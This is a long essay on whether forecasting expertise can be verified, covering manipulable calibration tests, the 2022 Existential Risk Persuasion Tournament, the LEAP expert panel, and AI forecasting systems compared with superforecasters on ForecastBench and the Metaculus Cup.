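Over ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry, all equally likely if each day has a 50% chance of rain. The tester can therefore fail the "always 50%" forecast on up to 51 of them (5%), perhaps including ten dry days in a row, so this forecast is no longer safe. But if all ten days are dry, he must pass someone who forecast that with certainty. The strategic forecaster therefore looks for a way of choosing her forecast at random that keeps her chance of failing at or below 5%, whichever sequence occurs.

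The proof that one exists treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an imaginary opponent, Nature:

1. Nature chooses a law of events and the forecaster chooses what to announce. Both may choose at random. She wants to pass and Nature wants her to fail.
2. Suppose Nature has to go first and reveal its method. If it will toss a coin between a rainy law and a dry one, the average of the two is itself a law. She announces that average. It is the truth, so she passes with 95% probability.
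3. The minimax theorem of game theory says that in a game like this, a player who may randomise loses nothing by going first. So she can fix a mixture of announcements in advance, knowing nothing about Nature's choice, and still pass with 95% probability.
4. One law open to Nature gives a 100% chance to a single sequence, such as ten dry days. Her mixture works against every law of this kind, so it works against every sequence.

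Earlier proofs restricted what the tester could look at. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, let him examine a complete theory in any way he liked. A strategic forecaster can still avoid rejection for any number of days she chooses in advance, with a probability as close to 95% as she wants. Their result requires the set of possible laws to be convex, meaning that the average of any two possible laws is also possible, as in the second step above. The set must also be compact, a technical condition that lets them apply the minimax theorem.

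Keeping the test secret doesn't help much if the forecaster can guess how the tester will choose it, because she can prepare for a mixture of tests just as she would for one. If she can't guess, she may fail. Olszewski and Sandroni give an example in which no single strategy lets her pass every test the tester might choose.

Some tests are easy to cheat without any game theory. Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, considers a tester who passes any forecaster who gave the actual sequence of outcomes a higher probability than some benchmark did. Suppose the benchmark is a fair coin and the test lasts ten days. The forecaster picks one of the 1,024 possible sequences at random, declares it impossible and divides its probability equally among the others. This gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023, slightly higher than the coin's 1/1,024. She fails only if the sequence she ruled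 out occurs, which has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance. A tester who also looked at the log score would see how little she had achieved, since she beats the coin by only about 0.001 when the trick works and scores minus infinity when it doesn't.

### Assuming more about the world

The second step of the proof fails if the average of two possible laws is not itself possible. Suppose the tester knows that every day has a 90% chance of rain or that every day has a 10% chance, but doesn't know which. If it rains on at least six of ten days, he passes a forecaster who said 90%, and if it rains on fewer, he passes one who said 10%. A forecaster who knows the true law passes more than 99% of the time, but one who doesn't has to guess and can't guarantee herself much more than a 50% chance. If there were twenty possible laws, and the test lasted long enough to tell them apart, a guess would pass only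 about one time in twenty.

Pomatto worked out in general when such restrictions are enough. The result uses an imaginary outsider who knows which laws are possible but not which is true, and who predicts by averaging over them. The tester can expose strategic forecasters if some way of averaging gives predictions very different from those of every possible law. The tester can do this by passing only forecasters who gave what happened a higher probability than the outsider did. Pomatto proved that the best test for a given amount of data and a given risk of failing a true expert always takes this form.

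The drawback is that the tester has to be right about what is possible. If he allows only laws in which AI progress follows a smooth trend, he will fail an expert who correctly foresees a sudden jump. Some restrictions don't help at all. Olszewski and Sandroni show that strategic forecasters can still pass when the tester allows only laws in which the order of wet and dry days doesn't affect a sequence's probability, because the average of two such laws is also a law of this kind.

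A tester could instead give up the promise that a true expert will pass whatever the law is. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, gives the tester his own beliefs about which laws are likely, which he updates every day. A forecaster passes if she meets two conditions:

- In the long run, her forecasts give the actual events a higher probability than the tester's own forecasts do.
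- Her forecasts don't become almost identical to his too quickly.

Without the second condition, she could make bold forecasts until she got ahead by luck, then keep her lead by copying the tester for ever. A commentator who made one lucky call about AI in 2022 and has repeated the consensus since is doing much the same.

According to the tester's own beliefs, a strategic forecaster is certain to fail Stewart's test eventually. A true expert fails only if the tester quickly learns the true probabilities without her, in which case the tester hardly needs an expert. That risk seems acceptable, but the guarantee against strategic forecasters is only as reliable as the tester's beliefs. An official who has never thought about AI has no detailed beliefs to compare with an expert's, and the test has no deadline by which the official will know the result.

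### Asking for a complete theory

Forecasters normally give one probability at a time, so a tester sees only their forecasts for the path that events take. The tester could instead ask on the first day for a complete theory, which gives the chance of rain on the next day after every possible history. For ten days of weather, a complete theory contains 1,023 forecasts. Only ten of them will be compared with an outcome, but the tester can use the other 1,013 when deciding which sequences would count against the theory.

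Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that this extra information makes it possible to design a test that nobody can pass by randomising. Their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that can't be proved or refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that doesn't need this assumption. Olszewski and Sandroni also point out that the earlier test could be strange to use. If someone forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day and it is then dry on exactly every third day, no researcher could determine whether the earlier test rejects her.

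Both tests can take a long time to catch a strategic forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni had already shown that she can delay rejection for as long as she chooses, so only a tester with unlimited data can be sure of having a chance to catch her. They also don't claim that a strategic forecaster is likely to fail their own test, or that a theory which passes must be close to the truth.

A forecaster could publish today what she will think in 2028 if AI still can't do some particular job. She would then find it harder to explain away a failure, and readers could see whether her view of the long run depends on anything that might happen soon. Nobody could write out a complete theory of AI progress this way, because even twenty yes-or-no milestones that resolve one after another would require more than a million probabilities.

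### Comparing forecasters with one another

When two forecasters disagree, a tester can use each to check the other. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a test called cross-calibration, which looks separately at each combination of forecasts. Suppose Ann gives a 40% chance of a rise in unemployment in each of 200 months, and it rises in 80 of them. She looks perfectly calibrated. But Ben said 30% in half of those months, when unemployment rose 30 times, and 50% in the other half, when it rose 50 times. The tester finds that Ben was right in both halves, while Ann's forecasts were too high in the first and too low in the second, so her errors cancelled out overall.

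If one of the forecasters knows the true probabilities, she will pass this test whatever the others do. Feinberg and Stewart prove that a strategic forecaster will fail it for all but a small set of possible laws ("small" in a technical sense, so those laws aren't necessarily improbable). Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein found a simpler comparison that also works if one forecaster is informed. The tester multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to the actual outcomes and picks the forecaster with the higher product. They showed that after a fixed number of days, which depends on how sure the tester wants to be, a strategic forecaster is unlikely to win unless her forecasts have been close to the true probabilities almost every day.

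Both comparisons work poorly if none of the forecasters is informed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's method still picks a winner. Olszewski and Sandroni's *Manipulability of comparative tests* (2009) proves that if a test is guaranteed to pass a true theory, apart from a small risk of error, then several strategic forecasters can independently produce theories that are all likely to pass, however events turn out.

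A tester can avoid this by no longer guaranteeing that true experts will pass. Feinberg and Stewart describe a stricter version of cross-calibration that two strategic forecasters can't both pass, except on a small set of sequences, but some true experts will fail it. They also assume that the forecasters don't coordinate their random choices. If they did, the tester would in effect be judging a single forecaster.

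### Contracts that only the informed would accept

A contract meant to attract only informed forecasters won't screen out strategic ones, who know nothing but choose a theory to pass the test, if they are just as likely to pass. Suppose the tester pays $1,000 to anyone who submits a theory but charges them $10,000 if it fails. An informed forecaster with a 5% chance of failing expects to make $500, so she accepts. If a strategic forecaster can also pass 95% of the time, she expects to make $500 and accepts too.

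Olszewski and Sandroni show in *A Nonmanipulable Test* that their test would deter someone who knows nothing if she judges every gamble by its worst case. She can't rule out a sequence of outcomes on which she is certain to fail, so she will refuse to risk $10,000. But they admit that a less pessimistic person might accept, and bluffers may well be less pessimistic.

That contract also needs unlimited data. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) considers contracts that depend on a single event with a limited number of outcomes. If experts have only the knowledge they start with, no such contract can separate them from charlatans, because any terms that every expert would accept would also attract every charlatan, whatever he believed. But Whitmeyer and Zhang found that a contract can do better if expertise includes knowing how to find out more.

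Suppose the question is whether a company will release a new model by June. The chance is 75% in a "fast" world and 25% in a "slow" one. The tester pays $3,700 to anyone who signs the contract, and the signer then names the outcome she thinks less likely. If that outcome happens, she pays the tester $8,000. An expert can spend $400 on research that has a 75% chance of correctly identifying the kind of world.

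| Who signs | Chance of paying the penalty | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A charlatan who thinks the two worlds equally likely | 50% | −$300 |
| An expert who does the research | 37.5% | +$300 |
| A charlatan who is certain that the world is fast | 25%, in his opinion | +$1,700 |

The expert accepts the contract because she can do the research after signing. An unsure charlatan can't, so he refuses, even if he starts with the same beliefs as the expert. But a charlatan who feels certain accepts eagerly. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to experts can deter every charlatan, because a charlatan might hold any belief that an expert holds before or after her research.

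In *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, Barreras and Riascos (2016) instead propose a contract that pays each forecaster according to how far her Brier score beats a rival's, plus a small bonus. Suppose the payment is $1,000 times her lead plus $10, and the true probability is 70%. A forecaster who knows this and says 70% earns $100 on average against a rival who says 40%. If she says 40% and her rival says 70%, she loses $80 on average. Someone who knows nothing and judges the contract by its worst case will refuse it, because her rival might be informed. This holds even for a contract on a single event.

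Barreras and Riascos's suggestion that their result concludes the debate seems premature. If two ignorant forecasters both say 50%, each collects the $10. The tester also has to set the bonus according to what the ignorant forecaster thinks is possible, and a wrongly confident forecaster will sign this contract too.

### What carries over to AI

AI forecasters are probably not using randomising schemes like these. Sandroni's proof shows that a winning mixture exists, but gives no practical way to find it. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that a strategic forecaster could pass only if she could factor large numbers, a problem so hard that many commercial codes depend on it. Foster's calibration recipe is easy to follow, but the forecaster must learn each outcome before making her next forecast. AI forecasters often have dozens of questions open at once and wait months for an answer.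 Foster and Vohra's proof requires far more than 1,000 forecasts to guarantee calibration to the nearest ten percentage points, and few people have made that many about AI.

Real testers also have no reason to promise that a true expert will pass no matter what process generates events. Stewart argues that such a promise makes sense only for someone extremely averse to uncertainty. A government can reasonably assume that AI systems won't lose half their abilities next month and regain them the month after. The impossibility theorem shows only that a tester who assumes nothing about the world can't validate a lone forecaster from her record, so expertise on AI may still be detectable.

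Proper scores don't solve this problem. A Brier score of 0.21 is the best anyone could expect if every event had a 70% chance of happening, but it is poor if a well-informed person could have been nearly certain of each answer. To judge the score, the tester would need to know how predictable the events were, and nobody knows that for AI. Foster and Vohra therefore regard proper scores as a good way to compare two forecasters, but not to validate a single forecaster.

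The remaining option is to compare forecasters with one another, as forecasting tournaments already do. But the theorems about such comparisons assume that somebody in the group knows the true probabilities, or that the ignorant forecasters act independently. Neither assumption is safe to make about AI forecasting. Perhaps nobody knows the chance of AGI by 2035, in which case the winner is only less wrong than the other forecasters. AI forecasters also read one another constantly, and if they all end up giving the same forecasts, cross-calibration is no stricter than ordinary calibration.

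The assumption that the strategic forecaster knows she is ignorant may be the least realistic of all, because most people who are wrong about AI believe what they say. Contracts, like the public bets some AI forecasters have made, deter people who privately doubt themselves but not people who are sincerely overconfident. Someone certain that AGI will arrive next year would willingly sign Whitmeyer and Zhang's contract.

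Calibration is weak evidence of knowledge even when nobody is trying to cheat. Anyone who knows the base rate, meaning how often such questions resolve as "yes", can be well calibrated by giving it as the forecast every time. A better-informed forecaster may, like Ann, be calibrated overall only because she expects too much of robots and too little of programming tools, and the errors cancel out. Poor calibration is more informative, because if events that someone calls 90% likely happen only half the time, listeners should stop taking her 90% at face value. If she is well calibrated, listeners should check how often her forecasts were far from the base rate, and whether she was right when she disagreed with other forecasters.

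## Does skill at ordinary forecasting carry over to AI?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave superforecasters and specialists the same long list of questions, some of them about AI. Enough of these have now resolved to compare the two groups. The specialists' forecasts of AI progress were more accurate, though both groups greatly underestimated it. The superforecasters had better track records on ordinary questions, so this result suggests that their skill does not fully carry over to AI.

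### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The Institute's forum series, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other accounts reverse the two numbers. The experts specialised in AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons or climate change, or in threats to humanity generally. In *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers had advertised for people willing to forecast over periods of less than three years, ten years, and thirty years or more.

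Participants went through four stages:

1. They forecast alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. Superforecasters and specialists discussed the questions in separate teams.
3. The organisers mixed the two groups in new teams.
4. Each team read another team's reasoning, and its members could revise their forecasts again.

The Institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. It hoped to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly moved either side.

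Some participants blamed the format in online discussions of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They had argued through written comments, and one remembered often waiting more than a week for a reply. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the specialists had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists were also an unusual sample, since about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many had therefore probably heard the arguments for rapid AI progress and for its dangers long before the tournament.

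### What the two groups expected of AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
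| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

We can estimate how strongly these results favour the specialists by dividing their probability for each result by the superforecasters'. This gives ratios of about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. But the same few years of progress in language models produced all four, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one result. One result with a typical ratio, just under 3 to 1, would move a reader from even odds to about 74% confidence that the specialists understood AI progress better.

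The specialists did only a little better, and their forecasts were still poor. On average, they gave less than a one-in-four chance to the outcomes that occurred, and about a one-in-twelve chance to the Olympiad result.

### Accuracy on all the questions

The specialists' lead on AI disappeared once the Institute scored all 38 questions together. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, too small a gap to distinguish from luck. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. This is roughly the distance from the median to the bottom 3%, so some kind of knowledge or skill clearly helped.

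Climate technology is part of the reason the groups came out level. Here people had expected too much:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Specialists' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In both fields the specialists expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. They may have been more optimistic about new technology in general, and happened to be right about AI. But the two fields had different specialists, and two climate questions are too few to show whether this explanation is correct.

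Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple baselines, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Assuming no change works well on questions like these, but it would have predicted AI benchmark results very poorly.

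The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Some people had guessed too high and others too low, and the median removed much of this error. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. A median also cannot correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes in the same direction, as they did about AI.

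### Does short-run accuracy tell us whom to believe about extinction?

The groups disagreed far more about the end of the century. According to the Institute, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

The Institute found no sign that the more accurate forecasters shared a view of these risks. It divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Had the more accurate forecasters shared a view, a government could have leaned towards it.

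One explanation is that the short-run questions didn't cover what people disagreed about. According to a passage a reader quotes from the original report, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both camps expected much the same by 2025, the Institute couldn't learn which camp was right about 2100 by scoring those forecasts, however many such questions it asked.

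The XPT also measured accuracy crudely. Each person's score rested on a few dozen questions, some of them closely related, so luck affected the scores a good deal. This pulls any real correlation towards zero, so the result doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for judging long-run risk. But nobody can cite the XPT to argue that we should relax because the best forecasters give low estimates of extinction, or that we should worry because they give high ones.

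It is also unclear how much the estimates themselves mean. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds (such as "1 in 10,000") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the wording probably affected tournament participants less, since the specialists already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This seems likely, but even a thousandfold reduction would turn 1% into 1 in 100,000, and nobody asked the participants for estimates in both formats.

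### A panel chosen for its standing

The Institute's later project, LEAP, asks a larger group to make forecasts about AI every month for three years. When Murphy and colleagues described it in November 2025, it had 339 specialists, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people from influential policy organisations. The Institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

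Murphy and colleagues looked for the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they chose LEAP's participants by standing, much as the European Commission and the United Nations chose their panels. This makes LEAP a good test of the advice governments already get. The Institute says it intends to identify the most accurate specialists once enough questions have resolved, but until then LEAP can't show what those specialists believe.

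The specialists take the task seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers, with few statistically significant differences between the groups. For the sort of question LEAP asks, then, it may not matter much which of these professions a legislator consults. Individual specialists differ a great deal, as their forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems show. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, only one of which had been solved when the panel answered. Asked how likely AI was to solve one by 2040, or substantially help to, a quarter of the specialists gave more than an 81% chance and another quarter gave less than 30%.

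Even a careful survey can mislead people who read only the summary. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked panellists to predict what the panel would say in 2030 about which had come closest. Readers objected that the Institute had presented the answers as direct estimates of how likely each scenario was. The Institute revised both the report and the post, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

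Most LEAP forecasts are for 2030 or 2040, so few have resolved. One early forecast was too low. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median specialist expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

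The relevant set had only 15 problems, so solving a few more was enough to look like five years of progress in a few weeks. A reader of the post pointed out that the best earlier models had solved one problem each and that GPT-5.2 solved five. Between them, the earlier models had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by AI systems. The specialists still guessed too low, but on this test a difference of very few problems can make a forecast look badly wrong.

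The panel's forecast for METR's software tasks is also on course to be too low. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that AI could reliably complete were 1.5 hours long. By 8 May, AI had nearly reached the length that the panel expected for the end of the year.

Superforecasters are no longer reliably more cautious than specialists. In that April survey, their median date for AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success was 2028, while the specialists' was 2030. Superforecasters had also revised their views of AI's overall importance more. Among people who answered the same question in both 2025 and 2026, the Institute found that superforecasters raised their expected rating of AI's impact by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale and specialists by 0.20. Willingness to revise is supposed to be one of a superforecaster's strengths, and they seem to have shown it here, but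 it will take another year or two to find out whether they have revised enough.

### Forecasts made by machines

AI systems now do the work of superforecasters for a few dollars, and some appear to do it about as well. They offer another way to study whether general forecasting skill carries over to AI, because a system that matches superforecasters on ordinary questions might also be better at predicting AI progress.

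The main comparison comes from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which tests AI systems on a regularly renewed set of questions. Nobody knows the answers when the systems make their forecasts, so the systems can't have read them during training. Half of the questions come from data series on subjects such as conflicts, share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often require judgement about a one-off event.

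In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The best of these, from Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to revise them, while the AI systems have kept improving since then. The Institute has to estimate how those people would have done on later questions, and it concedes that such estimates get less reliable with time. It plans a new round with superforecasters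 this autumn.

Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying. ForecastBench shows every participant a recent market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much of a good score comes from the price alone. The benchmark's scale gives 50 points to someone who says 50% every time and 100 to someone who is always certain and right, with an adjustment for how hard the questions were:

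| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, given the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who repeats the price they were shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Most systems would have scored higher by copying the market price. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus argues that the correction isn't needed for those two because other people had already singled them out. Without it, both seem to add information that the price lacks. But the superforecasters' result comes from only 57 resolved questions, so the one-point gap between them and Cassi isn't meaningful.

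Earlier claims that AI had caught up rested on weaker evidence. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) reported in *AIA Forecaster* that a system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. They tested it mainly on questions that had already resolved, so the system could have found articles revealing the answers. Metaculus reviewed such claims in *AI forecasting in 2026* and didn't accept them as proof. In its own live comparisons, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in each of four quarters up to mid-2025, and the professionals were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026.

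Then, on 5 September, a bot won the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament that the site runs each season. Bots also came second and fifth, with humans third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, the Hindustan Times reports. Luck can strongly affect the result of a single tournament, and the entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. But three bots in the top five, from hundreds of entrants, would be hard to explain if bots were still much worse than good human forecasters.

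AI systems probably forecast as well as superforecasters working alone on questions that resolve within a few months. It is less clear whether they match a team of superforecasters who talk to one another and keep updating their forecasts, which is how Good Judgment says its forecasters normally work.

### Do the machines underestimate AI too?

Astral Codex Ten says that the top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. Its main example is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by the end of the year.

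It is too early to count that forecast as a miss, because a company's claim to have solved a problem doesn't establish that it has. In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium Problems. In October it released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts a solution only after it has been published and other mathematicians have had at least two years to examine it. Forecasters' questions may require less than that, and the announcement certainly makes 5% look low.

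Even if mathematicians accept a proof, one success at a forecast probability of 5% wouldn't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, because about one in twenty such events should happen. The Metaculus Cup may be a better example. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July that Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup. By then, a bot had already come third in the spring and others were near the top of the summer table. These forecasters were experienced, and they were predicting AI progress at their own hobby only two months ahead.

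It wouldn't be very surprising if AI forecasters shared human forecasters' error, because developers train them on human writing and reward them for habits that work on ordinary questions. If they do share it, agreement between human and AI forecasters on an AI question adds little evidence that the forecast is right, however many systems one consults.

### Why did nearly everyone guess too low?

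Some of the forecasters whom Astral Codex Ten spoke to think the missed AI forecasts since 2022 need no special explanation. Good forecasters sometimes get things wrong, and AI's abilities tend to improve together, so the many misses may reflect a single underestimate of the pace of AI progress over four years. On this view, future errors are as likely to be overestimates as underestimates.

The superforecasters' XPT probabilities imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of seeing all four AI results in the table if the results were independent, which nobody should believe. But however closely they were linked, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the specialists at 8.6%. So if we treat the failure as a single event, the specialists' forecasts look like ordinary bad luck, but the superforecasters' would still require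 bad luck with a 1-in-43 chance.

The rival explanation is that the usual forecasting method misleads in AI. A good forecaster normally starts with a historical base rate and adjusts it slightly for what is unusual about the present case. In most fields this works better than reasoning from a grand theory, as Tetlock's foxes showed by out-forecasting his hedgehogs. In AI, however, the people who reasoned from a theory seem to have done better. Their theory drew on scaling laws, the finding that a language model's errors fall along a smooth curve as its builders add computing power and data. Anyone who trusted that curve in 2022, and knew how much companies would spend, had reason to expect unprecedented results.

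Events since 2022 help distinguish these explanations. A forecaster who has been surprised once can start from the new level, so one surprise shouldn't make her next forecast too low. The Institute published the XPT's AI misses in September 2025, yet two months later the LEAP panel guessed low on programming. Its forecast for METR's tasks the following spring looked low almost at once. These results, and the Metaculus Cup that followed, count against the idea of one isolated mistake. But the evidence is thin, because people picked out these few questions for their surprising results, and LEAP has asked many others.

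The case for theory also has weaknesses. We hear about scaling laws because they worked. Other people had equally confident theories that were wrong, including that language models would soon stop improving, and applying a general theory of falling technology costs to hydrogen would have produced badly wrong forecasts. Scaling laws also predict only how well a model will guess the next word in a text, so it takes judgement to forecast when one will win an Olympiad gold medal.

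I suspect that much of the trouble came from choosing the wrong base rate, not from using one. A forecaster can use history by noting that machines have never done a task before, or by measuring how much their scores have risen each year. Across the XPT as a whole, extrapolating the trend did at least as well as the best human forecasts. It also worked well for AI forecasting itself. In October 2025 the Institute extended a straight line through ForecastBench scores, without any deep theory of intelligence, and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, four months before the central date, it announced that AI had probably matched them.

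Whom a listener should trust depends on which explanation is right. If forecasters made one large mistake, she should go on trusting superforecasters about AI as she would about elections, and should treat specialists who expected fast progress as having been right once. If base rates mislead in this field, a good record on elections is little reason to trust someone's AI forecasts. She should then look for people who can explain what drives AI progress and what that implies for next year, and check whether their forecasts continue to be more accurate than a trend line. Either way, she should ask anyone whose forecast falls well below the trend to explain what will slow progress down.

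She can't easily combine the strengths of both by asking an AI forecaster to assume the faster view. People at the Institute told Astral Codex Ten that when someone tries this, the system just raises its numbers on everything to do with AI, without working out what would follow from that view.

### Predicting abilities and predicting their effects

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what AI systems can do. Governments mostly want to know what will happen to jobs, growth and public safety, and somebody may be good at forecasting AI's capabilities but poor at forecasting these effects. The commentator Richard Hanania distinguishes two predictions by people in the AI industry: that AI will improve very fast, and that it will transform the world. He thinks they have clearly been right about the first, so he is more puzzled to see so little growth, job loss or disruption.

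The second prediction could still be right despite his observation, because companies need time to reorganise their work, and few people who expect AI to transform the economy said that it would have finished by now. But his observation does mean that success at predicting benchmark scores doesn't show that someone's forecast about unemployment is reliable. An engineer may predict the next model's scores perfectly and then assume, with no particular evidence, that firms will replace their staff as soon as they can.

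In the XPT's hydrogen and carbon-capture forecasts, people misjudged how much anyone would build and how quickly costs would fall, even though machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air already existed and worked. The specialists' errors were larger than the superforecasters' on both questions, so the superforecasters' caution, which hurt them on AI benchmarks, may help them on AI's effects. Two questions about another technology can't establish this, but it would be a mistake to assume that the group with the better benchmark forecasts will be better at everything else.

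LEAP has asked its panel directly about AI's effects. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median specialist expects AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The median specialist also expected people with a year's experience or less to remain about 7% of the largest technology companies' recruits until 2040, while superforecasters expected their share to recover to 10%. Even panellists whose forecasts agree give different reasons. Some blame AI for the shortage of junior jobs and others blame the wider economy, so a correct forecast of 7% wouldn't show that the forecaster understood AI's part in the shortage.

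The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. It covers labour force participation in rich countries, the share of American output from software and information services, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave Bostrom's affirmation a 1% chance, and specialists gave it 9%. The economic questions should be the first sizeable test of whether the people who were less wrong about AI's abilities are also less wrong about its effects.

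## Can skill be shown before the outcome is known, or when it lies decades away?

Governments writing AI policy this year can't wait until 2030 for the next XPT scores, so researchers have looked for signs of skill that appear sooner. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected more than 40 measures from earlier research and sorted them into five groups, ranked roughly by how closely they correlate with forecasting skill. The first four, starting with the strongest, are past accuracy; agreement with other forecasters; habits such as revising forecasts often; and intelligence and thinking style. Expertise, which here means things like education, publications, media appearances and knowledge of the subject, comes last, so a CV seems to be among the least useful signs even though it is the easiest to check.

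### A one-hour test

Himmelstein and colleagues (2024), in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, tried to replace months of forecasting with a one-hour test. Some of its tasks measure how well people reason about probability. Suppose one in ten new companies in an industry succeeds, and successful companies are three times as likely as failed ones to have had a good early review. A company with a good review then has a 25% chance of success, but someone who forgets how rare success is might say 75%. In other tasks, people have to continue a pattern or notice that 1 in 10 is more than 9 in 100. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at updating on evidence predicted forecasting accuracy even after the researchers accounted for general intelligence.

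The test also includes real forecasting questions. People answer each one with five increasing numbers, as Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues explain in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*. For next month's oil price, someone might give the prices they think it has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. These questions take a month or more to resolve, so the hour covers only taking the test.

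Himmelstein and colleagues report that the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy about a wide variety of events. Variance measures how widely people differ in accuracy, so the figure doesn't mean that high scorers are right 75% of the time. The test scores leave a quarter of the variance unexplained, and the typical error is the square root of the variance, so guessing a person's accuracy from her score typically produces half the error of assuming she is average. In an earlier version of the test, the cognitive tasks alone, which give a result the same day, explained only about 40% of the variance, which reduces the typical error by less than a quarter.

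Test designers can easily choose tasks that happen to suit the people they first tried them on, so such figures often shrink in a new group. Another team developed adaptive tests, which match tasks to each person's level, as some school exams do. When the team checked the chosen tasks on an independent dataset, the scores still correlated strongly with forecasting accuracy.

The top 20% of scorers on the Forecasting Proficiency Test forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. But a third of the superforecasters who took it scored below the 75th percentile, so selecting only the top quarter would exclude them. The test is also better at identifying poor forecasters than at picking out the very best.

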